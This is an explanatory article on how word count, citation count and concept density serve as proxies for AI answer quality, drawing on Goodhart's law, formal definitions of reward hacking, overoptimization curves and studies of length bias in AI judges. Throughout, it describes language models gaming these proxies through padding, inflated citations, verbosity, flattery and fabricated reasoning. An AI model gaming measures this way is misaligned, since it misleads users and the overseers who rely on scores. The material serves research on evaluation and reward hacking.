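# Word count, citation count and concept density as measures of AI answer quality, and how language models game them

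## What is counted, and what it is meant to stand for

Word count, citation count and concept density are easy to measure, so people and software often use them as proxies for the quality of a language model's answer, which is hard to measure. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text in reply to a request. Its answer may run to six words or several thousand, cite no sources or fifty, and touch on one idea or many, but the person who asked rarely cares about these numbers in themselves.

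Quality itself is slow and expensive to judge. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five specialists with advanced degrees to rank research reports written by competing AI systems. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes on average, and 90 minutes when the specialists also marked each report's relevance, coverage and citations. At their average pay of $31 an hour, that comes to about $25 for the first task and $46 for the second. Two specialists who ranked the same pair of reports agreed only 55.0% of the time. Some of that disagreement comes from strict scoring, and agreement rises to 82.9% if cases where only one of the two called a tie get half credit. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe expert assessment in general as thorough but costly and inconsistent, and the older automatic measures as fast and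 consistent but mostly limited to detecting overlaps in wording.

### The parts of response quality

Response quality is how well an answer serves the question. It has five parts: correctness, support, completeness, relevance and concision.

An answer is correct if its statements are true and, above all, if it gives the right reply to the question. It is supported if the sources it cites back up the claims they accompany, where a claim is a single statement that a reader can check on its own. An answer can be one without being the other. *Cite Pretrain* (2025), a study of models trained to name the documents they draw on, found that its best small model cited the right document but gave the wrong answer in 6.2% of examples. *DREAM* (2026), a comparison of three open-source research systems, found the opposite case. Smolagents Open Deep Research had the best overall scores for factuality,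 writing and coverage of key information (75.95 for coverage), but scored 4.78 for citation integrity, mainly because it rarely tied a claim to a specific source.

Completeness means that the answer contains every point the question requires, and relevance means that it keeps to material bearing on the question. *Demo* (2025), a paper on answering medical questions about long COVID, illustrates both with a borrowed example. When asked for the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear energy, a system gives an incomplete answer if it lists only the benefits, and an irrelevant one if it discusses nuclear bombs without connecting them to power generation. Evaluators need both measures because a system can make an answer more complete by adding more material, whether or not all of it is relevant. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark of questions about images, scores both for this reason. In their benchmark, Hwang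 and colleagues measure relevance as the share of paragraphs that directly address the question, having noticed that research systems stray off topic more often than they make things up outright.

A concise answer is no longer than it needs to be. Concision overlaps with relevance but differs from it, because a relevant point can still appear three times. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026), another test of research systems, gives conciseness and redundancy a separate score. Padding is text that lengthens an answer without adding anything the reader needs.

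Two fractions express much of this:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{required points the answer contains}}{\text{all required points}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{content both correct and needed}}{\text{all content in the answer}}$$

Coverage is also called recall. If someone asks for one date and the answer is a whole encyclopedia article, the answer probably has full coverage and very low precision.

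Experts disagree about how much weight each part should get. One specialist in Hwang and colleagues' study tended to prefer the reports they had rated highly for relevance and coverage, while another put far more weight on whether the citations backed the claims.

### The three counts

Word count is the number of words in the answer. Researchers sometimes count characters instead, or tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), a study of answer lengths, counted tokens with each model's own method of splitting text, so the same sentence could have different lengths for different models. The argument for treating length as a sign of quality is that a complete answer needs more words. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for systems that write research reports, average reports ranged from about 1,800 words for Perplexity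 to more than 7,500 for Google's Gemini. Longer reports scored better. The paper's explanation is that they often meet more of the marking criteria, so evaluators don't necessarily prefer verbosity.

Citation count is the number of citations in the answer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and separately measures the spread of citations over different sources with Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source $i$. Ten citations have an entropy of 0 if they all go to one paper and about 3.3 if each goes to a different paper. Citations might indicate quality because readers can use them to check the answer's claims. The count doesn't measure citation accuracy, which is whether the sources support those claims.

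Concept density is the number of distinct ideas, claims, entities or technical terms per unit of text, and it depends a good deal on which of these is counted. It is meant to show knowledge of a subject, on the assumption that someone who has it will mention particulars (names, mechanisms, exceptions) rather than generalities. There are doubts about this too. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trained a system to review scientific papers, rewarded well-grounded criticism because listing more weaknesses does not make a review better.

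All of these counts are easy to make and repeatable, and none needs an expert. A word processor counts words instantly, a short script finds citation marks, and a term-spotting program or a second language model can list the concepts. Two people who count the words in an answer under the same rule will get the same number.

These measures apply only to the visible answer. Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training methods, treats this reasoning as separate from the answer. The two can differ enormously in length. If a model reasons for ten thousand words and then replies in six, the word count is six.

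### Explicit and implicit use

A count enters an evaluation explicitly when someone sets it as a target, as a user does by asking for "at least 1,500 words", or computes it as a metric. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used length targets to train a model for long-form writing in *LongWriter-Zero*. For each request, another model estimated a suitable range of lengths, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. An output within the range received a length reward of 1. The reward for a shorter output was its length divided by the lower limit, so a 1,350-word essay would get 0.5. The reward fell in a similar way for outputs above the range. Wu and colleagues also penalized repetition, because a model can easily reach a target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs.

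DeepResearch Bench, a widely used test of systems that search the web and write reports, has an explicit citation metric. According to *FS-Researcher* (2026), a language model pairs each statement with the web address cited for it, merges duplicates, reads the page and decides whether it supports the statement. The system's "effective citations" score is the average number of supported pairs per task. This is better than a raw count because unsupported citations are excluded, but the score still rises when a report adds an unnecessary statement that its source supports.

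A count is used implicitly when models are compared and trained. In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or calls a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer its answer. The judge may be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model used to score or compare answers. Wu and colleagues, for instance, had a language model judge all 600 comparisons between their model's replies to 100 writing requests and those of six other models. Much of the appeal of AI judges is their low cost. Lambert puts a human preference judgment at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and an AI judgment at less than a cent.

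A reward model is a model trained on human preferences to give any answer a single number, its reward, which developers then use to train another model. In the usual form, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers predict how likely a person is to prefer answer A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer with a one-point lead has about a 73% probability of being preferred. In the next step, preference training, developers adjust a model to produce the kind of answer that people, AI judges or reward models prefer. Some evaluations and training runs instead use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for a question, which a judge uses to mark the answer. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts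 for a museum exhibit. It includes a hard rule that the answer must name exactly five artifacts and a softer "principle" that the language should be engaging.

Length, citations and concepts can affect preference training even when no part of it mentions them. Hou and colleagues point out that the reason behind a preference is generally unknown, perhaps even to the person who expressed it. Lambert observes that longer answers can feel more thorough, helpful or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. When a hurried rater picks the longer answer for that reason, the record shows only which answer won. A reward model trained on many such records can learn to score longer answers higher, and a model trained on its scores will write longer answers, although nobody set a word target. Word count has still become a target, so it falls under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends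 to stop being a good one once people aim at it.

Instructions to AI judges do not always separate explicit criteria from implicit ones. MT-Bench is an early test of chat models. Its judge prompt, which Lambert also reproduces, lists "level of detail" among the factors to consider and, a few lines later, forbids the judge to let length influence the verdict. A judge probably cannot fully obey both instructions. The prompt for judging writing in *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) explicitly makes the right length one of the criteria.

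A rubric can reward length even if no criterion mentions it, since a longer answer has more chances to satisfy each item. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested this on 406 clinical scenarios by asking two models for concise, default or detailed responses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median response grew from about 500 characters to about 1,900, and both models' scores rose with length. The higher scores may still have been deserved, since some of the added text presumably contained points that a doctor would want.

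### Three answers to one question

The example here is the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with three invented answers. Current models rarely get this question wrong, but it is a useful example because the reader can check the answer.

- The short answer: "The capital of Australia is Canberra."
- The padded answer: "That is an interesting question, and many people find the answer surprising. Countries choose their capitals for many different reasons, and Australia is no exception. The capital of Australia is Canberra. In short, the city that serves as the Australian capital is Canberra." It has one reference, to a government website.
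- The wrong answer: "The capital of Australia is Sydney. Arthur Phillip founded the settlement in 1788 and named it after Lord Sydney. The city lies on Port Jackson, in New South Wales, and is home to the Sydney Opera House, which Jørn Utzon designed and Queen Elizabeth II opened in 1973. It hosted the Summer Olympics in 2000." It has six references, one for the opening sentence and five for the facts after it.

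For the table, a concept is a date or a named person, place, building or event that the question does not already contain.

| Answer | Words | Citations | Distinct concepts | Concepts per 100 words | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 0 | 1 | 17 | Yes |
| Padded | 43 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Wrong | 55 | 6 | 12 | 22 | No |

The wrong answer ranks first on every count, and also on concepts divided by length. Of the two correct answers, the padded one has more words and citations than the short one.

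Ranking the answers by coverage and precision reverses the order. The question has one required point, Canberra, so the short and padded answers have full coverage and the wrong answer has none. Precision, the share of sentences that are both correct and needed, is 1 out of 1 for the short answer and 0 out of 4 for the wrong one. The padded answer scores 1 out of 4 because its other sentences are filler or repetition.

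Checking the references would not be enough to expose the wrong answer. Everything after its opening sentence is true, so five of its six references could be faultless, for a citation accuracy of 83%. The Sydney answer scores 0 under the rule in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), which instructs an AI judge that unrelated truths do not make up for getting the central fact wrong. However, the judge in that study receives evidence to check the answer against. A rater who does not know the capital of Australia, and does not look it up, can judge the answer only by its counts.

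## Why a count stops tracking quality once it becomes the target

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they began to set targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to choose the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the chosen measures seemed to have fared worst. In *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper for a conference in Sydney, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

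The familiar wording of Goodhart's law came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses the auditing of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." As McIntyre (2000) notes in a short history of the law, Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, who had written about it a year earlier in an essay on accountability. Her sentence reads like a rule without exceptions, while Goodhart had described a tendency. A rule that strict doesn't fit word counts and citation counts, which can keep tracking quality under a fair amount of pressure before they fail.

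### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. More than one can operate at once.

Regressional Goodhart is a matter of noise. If a count equals quality plus some random error, then picking the highest count also picks large errors. A program that measures concept density might count "AI judge" and "LLM evaluator" as two concepts, for example. Out of a hundred answers, the one with the highest density probably does contain many ideas, but it is also probably one that the program overcounted. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, the expected share of an unusually high score that reflects real quality is

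$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

With equal variances, the answer's quality is on average half as far above the norm as its score is. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats this as the easiest mechanism to counter, since an evaluator who knows how noisy a measure is can discount high scores accordingly.

If the errors in a count follow a bell curve, they make it a weaker measure of quality, but a higher count still means higher expected quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that count and quality are negatively correlated among the highest counts if very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large differences in quality. Word count may well have errors of this kind, because there is a limit to how good an answer can be, but a model that gets stuck repeating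 itself can write thousands of words.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes answers outside the range in which anyone observed the correlation between a measure and quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length as their example. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers past the point where extra text helps. Gao and colleagues report seeing this in other experiments, where models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable.

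Citation count is an example of causal Goodhart. Thorough research tends to produce both a good answer and many citations. Telling a model to include ten citations changes the count without adding any research, so there is no reason to expect a better answer.

In adversarial Goodhart, somebody with different goals responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the (possibly apocryphal) reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Similarly, a supplier of training examples might pad them if a company pays by the word. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems historically correct, because noise is present before anyone sets a target, whereas Goodhart described relationships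 that broke down afterward.

### The argument and its premises

The case against using a count as a target has four premises:

1. Among ordinary answers, a higher count goes with higher quality.
2. It is possible to raise the count without raising quality.
3. Raising the count in that way is cheaper than raising quality.
4. The optimizer, meaning whatever selects or adjusts the answers, responds only to the count.

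If all four are true, pressure will mostly raise the count, and the correlation that justified using the count will weaken. Whether quality falls depends on whether the additions do any harm.

Premise 1 is often true. Longer research reports scored better in *ResearchRubrics*, for example. The premise is false for some questions, such as the one about Australia's capital, where a longer reply is no better. But the argument doesn't depend on it. The correlation explains why people adopt the count, and if there is no correlation, the count is misleading from the start.

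Premise 2 is hard to dispute for word count, as the padded answer about Canberra shows. Citation count is nearly as easy to raise, because a model can cite a second source for a statement that already has one. Stricter measures, such as DeepResearch Bench's count of supported citations, are harder to inflate this way.

Premise 3 is the weakest because it depends on how good the answers already are. If an answer omits three required points that the model could have supplied, adding them takes about as little effort as padding, and it improves the answer. After that, the next improvement may require finding a new source or working out a difficult step, while another general remark still takes only a few words. Count and quality should therefore rise together at first and diverge later.

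Premise 4 is rarely completely true. A rater who likes long answers will still reject obvious nonsense, and Wu and colleagues combined their length target with a penalty for repetition. In such cases, the argument applies to the part of the score that comes from the count, and only to the extent that the rest of the score doesn't penalize the padding.

### A model with five required points

The following model uses invented numbers. A question needs five points, and each of the first five claims in an answer supplies one of them and adds 1 to quality. Of any further claims, 20% are false and cost 0.5 each, because they may mislead the reader. The other 80% are true but unneeded and cost 0.1 each in reading time. A further claim therefore costs 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 on average, and the quality of an answer with $n$ claims is

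$$Q(n) = \begin{cases} n & \text{if } n \le 5 \\ 5 - 0.18\,(n-5) & \text{if } n > 5 \end{cases}$$

| Claims | False | True but unneeded | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 15 | 2 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 5 | 20 | 0.5 |

Someone who studied only ordinary answers would have good reason to trust the claim count. If those answers contain one to seven claims, with each number equally common, the correlation between claim count and quality is 0.93. The correlation is high because most answers in that range are too short. From five claims upward, however, every extra claim lowers expected quality.

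This result depends on further claims adding errors or reading time. If they were all true and took no time to read, quality would stay at 5, and a higher count would be uninformative but harmless. If the question needed twenty points, a count of fifteen would be too low.

In this model, a fixed length penalty per claim does not work, because it treats the first five claims and the later ones alike. If each claim earns 1 point and loses $c$ points to the penalty, the score for $n$ claims is $(1-c)n$, which favors endless claims when $c < 1$ and no claims when $c > 1$. A target range, like the one Wu and colleagues used, does work, but someone has to estimate the right length for each question.

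Another option is to check facts. Suppose a checker gives 1 point for each true claim and deducts $k$ points for each false one. Each further claim is true 80% of the time, so it adds $0.8 - 0.2k$ points on average. If $k$ is more than 4, further claims lower the score on average, and the best-scoring answer has exactly five claims. A checker that misses half of the false claims and gives them credit must deduct more than 9 points for each one it catches to have the same effect. Checking that is accurate and easy to run can therefore keep a count useful, at least while padding carries a risk of error. If the model learns to pad only with true statements, a thirty-claim answer will get full marks despite a quality of 2.5.

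A flawed proxy can also be harmless without any penalty. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that always exceeds the true reward by the same amount. Its scores are too high, but they rank every answer correctly, so optimization against it does no damage, however strong.

### Prompts, selection and training

The harder someone optimizes for a count, the further it can drift from quality. The mildest way to optimize is usually to change the prompt. A user who asks for "a detailed answer with ten sources" changes what the model writes but not the model itself. An automated search goes further by trying many wordings and keeping the one that scores best. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case from work by Wahi in which a single prompt change raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system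 imitated the expected vocabulary. The system became no more precise at identifying defects.

Selection is usually stronger. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model writes $n$ answers to the same question, and a program returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the program always returns the answer with the most claims. In the five-point model, with one to seven claims equally likely, average quality rises from about 3.5 for a single answer to about 4.7 for the best of eight, because most short answers are missing something. With more samples, it falls back toward 4.64, the quality of a seven-claim answer. Selecting on a crude count clearly improves quality here, and the harm is slight because the program can return only what the model has already written, which is never more than seven claims.

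Training removes that limit. Each update starts from the model the previous one produced, so behavior that was rare at first can become normal, and later updates can make it more extreme. A model that started with one to seven claims can eventually reach thirty.

A model can game a count without intending to deceive anyone or knowing that the count exists. A selection program returns long answers because they score well, and training makes a model more likely to write the kind of answer that scored well before. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates a proxy, in their experiments because they thought their models were too weak to do it. They warned that more capable models might, and that their results might then no longer hold.

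### The definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking: optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They then asked which proxies make this possible. Their answer compares policies, where a policy is a rule for how to act, such as a particular way of answering questions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average proxy score of policy $\pi$, and let $J_2(\pi)$ be its average true reward. The proxy and the true reward are *hackable* if there are two available policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

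$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Changing from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the score but makes the real result worse. In the five-point model, for example, switching from a policy of always writing five claims to one of always writing ten doubles the count but lowers quality from 5 to 4.1.

A proxy can omit something valuable without becoming hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy score while lowering the owner's total. If it counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much to the owner. A checklist for grading answers carries the same risk when the items it omits together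 matter more than an item it includes.

Unhackable proxies are rare. If a system can choose any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward rates them all equally. Other unhackable proxies can exist when the system has a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of this result, in which such a proxy exists if the policies do not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation.

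This standard is demanding, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy fails it if any harmful change exists, however unlikely training is to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice, in which reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under some base policy, but optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. Suppose the base policy is the one that writes one to seven claims, with an average quality of 3.5. Training it to write ten claims would not be reward hacking by this definition, since 4.1 is still an improvement. Training it to write fifteen would be, because quality falls to 3.2.

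### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far developers can optimize a proxy before the real result gets worse. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model instead and called its score the gold reward. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on the results to serve as proxies. They optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against these proxies, using either best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model toward outputs that earn more reward.

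They tracked optimization by a distance, $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from those of the original. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. The gold reward closely followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

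The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures the early gain and $\beta$ the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce it. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and the whole gain is gone by twice that distance, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

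Larger proxy reward models and more preference data both gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. In these experiments, a common safeguard that penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. The authors attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since simple regressional noise could slow the gains but not reverse them.

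The gold reward model was only a stand-in for people, which is an important limitation for studying length. If it had picked up a length bias from human raters, padding would have raised the gold reward too, and the curves would understate the problem. Gao and colleagues say that their setup does not capture mismatches between the labels and what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the resulting win rates well. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so padding is probably only one of the ways models exploit these proxies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise treats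 verbosity, flattery and fabricated reasoning as strategies that work together.

The pattern also appears when an AI judge marks answers against a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. A stronger judge's score on separate test questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the judge used in training rose to 72%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports related experiments in which stronger judges' scores leveled off while a weak training judge's score kept rising.

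Other papers qualify the original result. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, selection methods such as best-of-$n$ have a "hacking threshold", beyond which more optimization no longer increases true reward. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that true reward can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the behavior that optimization favors.

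Developers can't tell which of these is happening from the proxy's score alone, because the score rises in every case. They need a second measure that isn't used in the optimization. Yang and colleagues used a judge that cost 20 times as much as the one they trained against, so they could afford to run it only once every 20 steps.

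## Word count and how much an answer says

A word count measures an answer's length, but not how much information it contains, how complete it is, or how much of it is padding. All of these can vary separately. If someone asks for the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear energy, an answer that makes one point about carbon emissions in five ways is long but contains little information. An answer with forty facts about the history of reactor design contains a lot of information but is incomplete, because it never mentions a drawback. An answer that gives two benefits and two drawbacks in eighty words may be all the person wants.

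Some padding, such as repetition and general remarks, adds no information. Other padding, like the facts about reactor design, is informative but useless to the person who asked. A judge may notice repetition and still reward irrelevant facts, so an experiment's results can depend on which kind of padding it uses.

### The case for length

Every required point takes some words to state, so an answer below a certain length must leave something out.

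*DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of professional research tasks, reran seven models on 24 tasks with the same research settings but a target length of 1,200 words. Reports by one of the models, Qwen3.8 Max, shrank by nearly half on average, from 2,252 words to 1,198, while their coverage of the required knowledge fell by about an eighth, from 49.1% to 43.3%. Some of the extra text in the longer reports was clearly useful, but on average it added much less coverage per word than the text in the shorter ones.

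Length bias is a preference for longer answers that the content does not justify. If one answer makes two of five required points in 100 words and another makes all five in 250, a sensible reader picks the longer one without being biased. Over a thousand such comparisons, length will predict the winner, and the results may look the same as those from raters who simply enjoy long texts. A correlation between length and winning therefore cannot establish length bias. To test for it, researchers have to vary either length or content while holding the other fixed.

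### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, put the argument for content into a formula. They define quality as how well an answer addresses an instruction according to a particular annotator, who may be a person or an AI judge. They then split this judged quality into two components:

- Desirability, $D_e(z|x)$, is the probability that annotator $e$ will accept answer $z$ to instruction $x$. It depends on such things as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. By definition, it does not depend on length.
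- Information mass, $H_e(z|x)$, is the amount of information in the answer. It generally grows with length.

Their central assumption is that the two add up:

$$Q_e(z|x) \propto D_e(z|x) + H_e(z|x)$$

They measure information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the answer is to someone who knows the instruction. Repeating a paragraph word for word adds no information mass, because the copy is completely predictable.

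Hu and colleagues tested the two components on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. In one set of trials, the researchers lowered desirability while keeping information mass about the same by asking GPT-4 for answers that were biased, self-contradictory, illogical, toxic or "verbose", meaning filled with broad, unrelated details. Each kind won far less than half of its comparisons with normal answers. Normal answers pasted three times over also lost more often than they won.

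In the other set, the researchers varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers had the highest win rate, followed by normal ones and then concise ones. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate from 50% to 70.2%. Word count and information mass rose together, and Hu and colleagues conclude that longer answers win more often mainly because they contain more information.

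The tripled answers show that GPT-4 was not simply counting words, but the rest of the argument is weaker. Entropy does not measure whether information is true or whether anyone needs it, so forty facts about reactor design would have a high information mass even if nobody needed them. In the experiment, unrelated detail counted against desirability instead. The formula can therefore explain a loss caused by irrelevant text, but it cannot predict that loss from the entropy.

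Adding the two components is also an assumption, and the experiments barely test it. They show that judged quality rises with each component, which would be equally true if quality were the product of the two. The difference matters for wrong answers, because enough information can make up for an answer being unacceptable in a sum, while a product gives an answer that nobody would accept a quality of zero however much information it contains.

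Asking for detail makes an answer longer, probably makes it cover more of the required points, and may also make it look more thorough than it is. GPT-4's preference for detailed answers could come from any of these effects. One of the paper's examples suggests that GPT-4 sometimes did prefer length alone. The task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 voted for a verbose answer where human voters chose a concise one.

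### Filler and missing text

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested padding and completeness separately. The padding test used 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge was supposed to call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1.

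| Judge | Bias toward the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

If Llama never called a tie, its score means that it chose the longer answer in 36 of the 50 pairs. (Elsewhere the paper describes all five judges as preferring concise answers. That contradicts these scores, which come from checking which answer in each pair was actually longer.)

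To test completeness, Soumik mechanically truncated answers and paired them with the full versions. Each of the five judges preferred the full answer in 88% to 100% of the 25 pairs. Llama and the two Gemini models could therefore detect missing content, but they still tended to reward filler. When one of them prefers a longer answer, the verdict alone doesn't show whether it rewarded more complete content or filler.

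Soumik describes Claude and GPT-4o as more sensitive to quality. That may be right, but a score of −0.12 is a margin of only six verdicts out of 50, and −0.04 is a margin of two. The truncation test was also fairly easy, since an answer that breaks off is easier to notice than a polished answer missing one required point. If concision is part of quality, the shorter answer should win whenever the extra text is filler. Calling a tie is then generous to padding, and GPT-4o's near-neutral score means it judged padding a little too leniently. All five models are now old, so the scores are better evidence that judges differ than of how biased current judges are.

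Some apparent length bias may be a preference for formatting, because long answers tend to have more headings and lists than short ones. Every judge except Llama reacted more strongly to markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, than to length, with bias scores of up to +0.76 when the content was identical. Two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average.

A judge that can check an answer against an official solution may have less reason to rely on length. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, gave 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers with rubrics. Longer answers to the same question scored higher. The median rank correlation between length and score ranged from 0.60 to 0.74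 across the judges, which looks like a strong length bias.

The two writers, however, earned almost the same share of full marks, 0.875 for Sonnet and 0.868 for Luna, although Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters, 2.3 times as long as Luna's. Luna's own scores rose from 0.790 at low effort to 0.934 at high effort while its answers stayed near 230 characters. Lin explains this as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. An answer that meets more of a question's criteria is both longer and better than competing answers, but a model gains nothing by habitually using more words than another model.

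This explanation is plausible, but equal averages do not prove it. Sonnet could have gained slightly from the length of its answers on most questions and lost heavily on a few. With 24 questions and no human marker, the data cannot rule that out.

### Long research reports

Research reports leave much more room for both information and padding, and benchmark results differ on whether length predicts their scores. In *ResearchRubrics*, the correlation between length and score is about 0.20 to 0.28 for the Gemini and ChatGPT research systems and lower for Perplexity's. At 0.20 to 0.28, length accounts for only 4% to 8% of the variation in scores. Gemini's reports, the longest, met 68% of the weighted criteria, and Perplexity's, the shortest, met 57%.

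Longer reports may score higher because they meet more criteria, but the paper mentions that the judge may also favor them for their length, even when it checks one criterion at a time. Separating these explanations would take experiments that vary length and hold information constant. Each system wrote one report per question, so the correlation for a system compares reports on different questions. A third possibility is therefore that some questions invite longer reports and also have easier criteria.

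Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, found almost no relationship between a report's word count and its average quality score. Across 800 reports, from 16 model configurations on 50 expert-level tasks, the correlation was −0.02. The rank correlation, which measures only whether longer reports tend to rank higher, was 0.10. Both figures could be near zero even if longer reports scored higher on some tasks and lower on others, so they also calculated a correlation for each task. It was between −0.2 and 0.2 for 36 of the 50.

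The scoring methods probably explain much of the difference. ResearchRubrics gives most of its points for specific content, which favors longer reports. DEER's judge rates reports from 1 to 10 on items that also cover structure, style and the soundness of the analysis, so an extra section can lower the ratings as easily as raise them. With DEER's full method, the scores of five AI judges had an average correlation of 0.73 with those of human experts, not far below the 0.81 between two experts. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, systems and judges, and nobody has scored the same reports with both methods.

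*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a report's length correlates with its completeness score and how padding affects that score. The researchers derived checklists from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports. Two AI judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, each used the checklists to score 989 reports by ten AI agents for completeness, from 0 to 100. Scores rose by 9.2 points per unit of log length with the DeepSeek judge and 5.7 with the GPT judge, so a report twice as long tended to score about 6.4 and 4.0 points higher, respectively. Agents that wrote more had often read more web pages too, but accounting for this only reduced the DeepSeek figure from 9.2 to 8.6.

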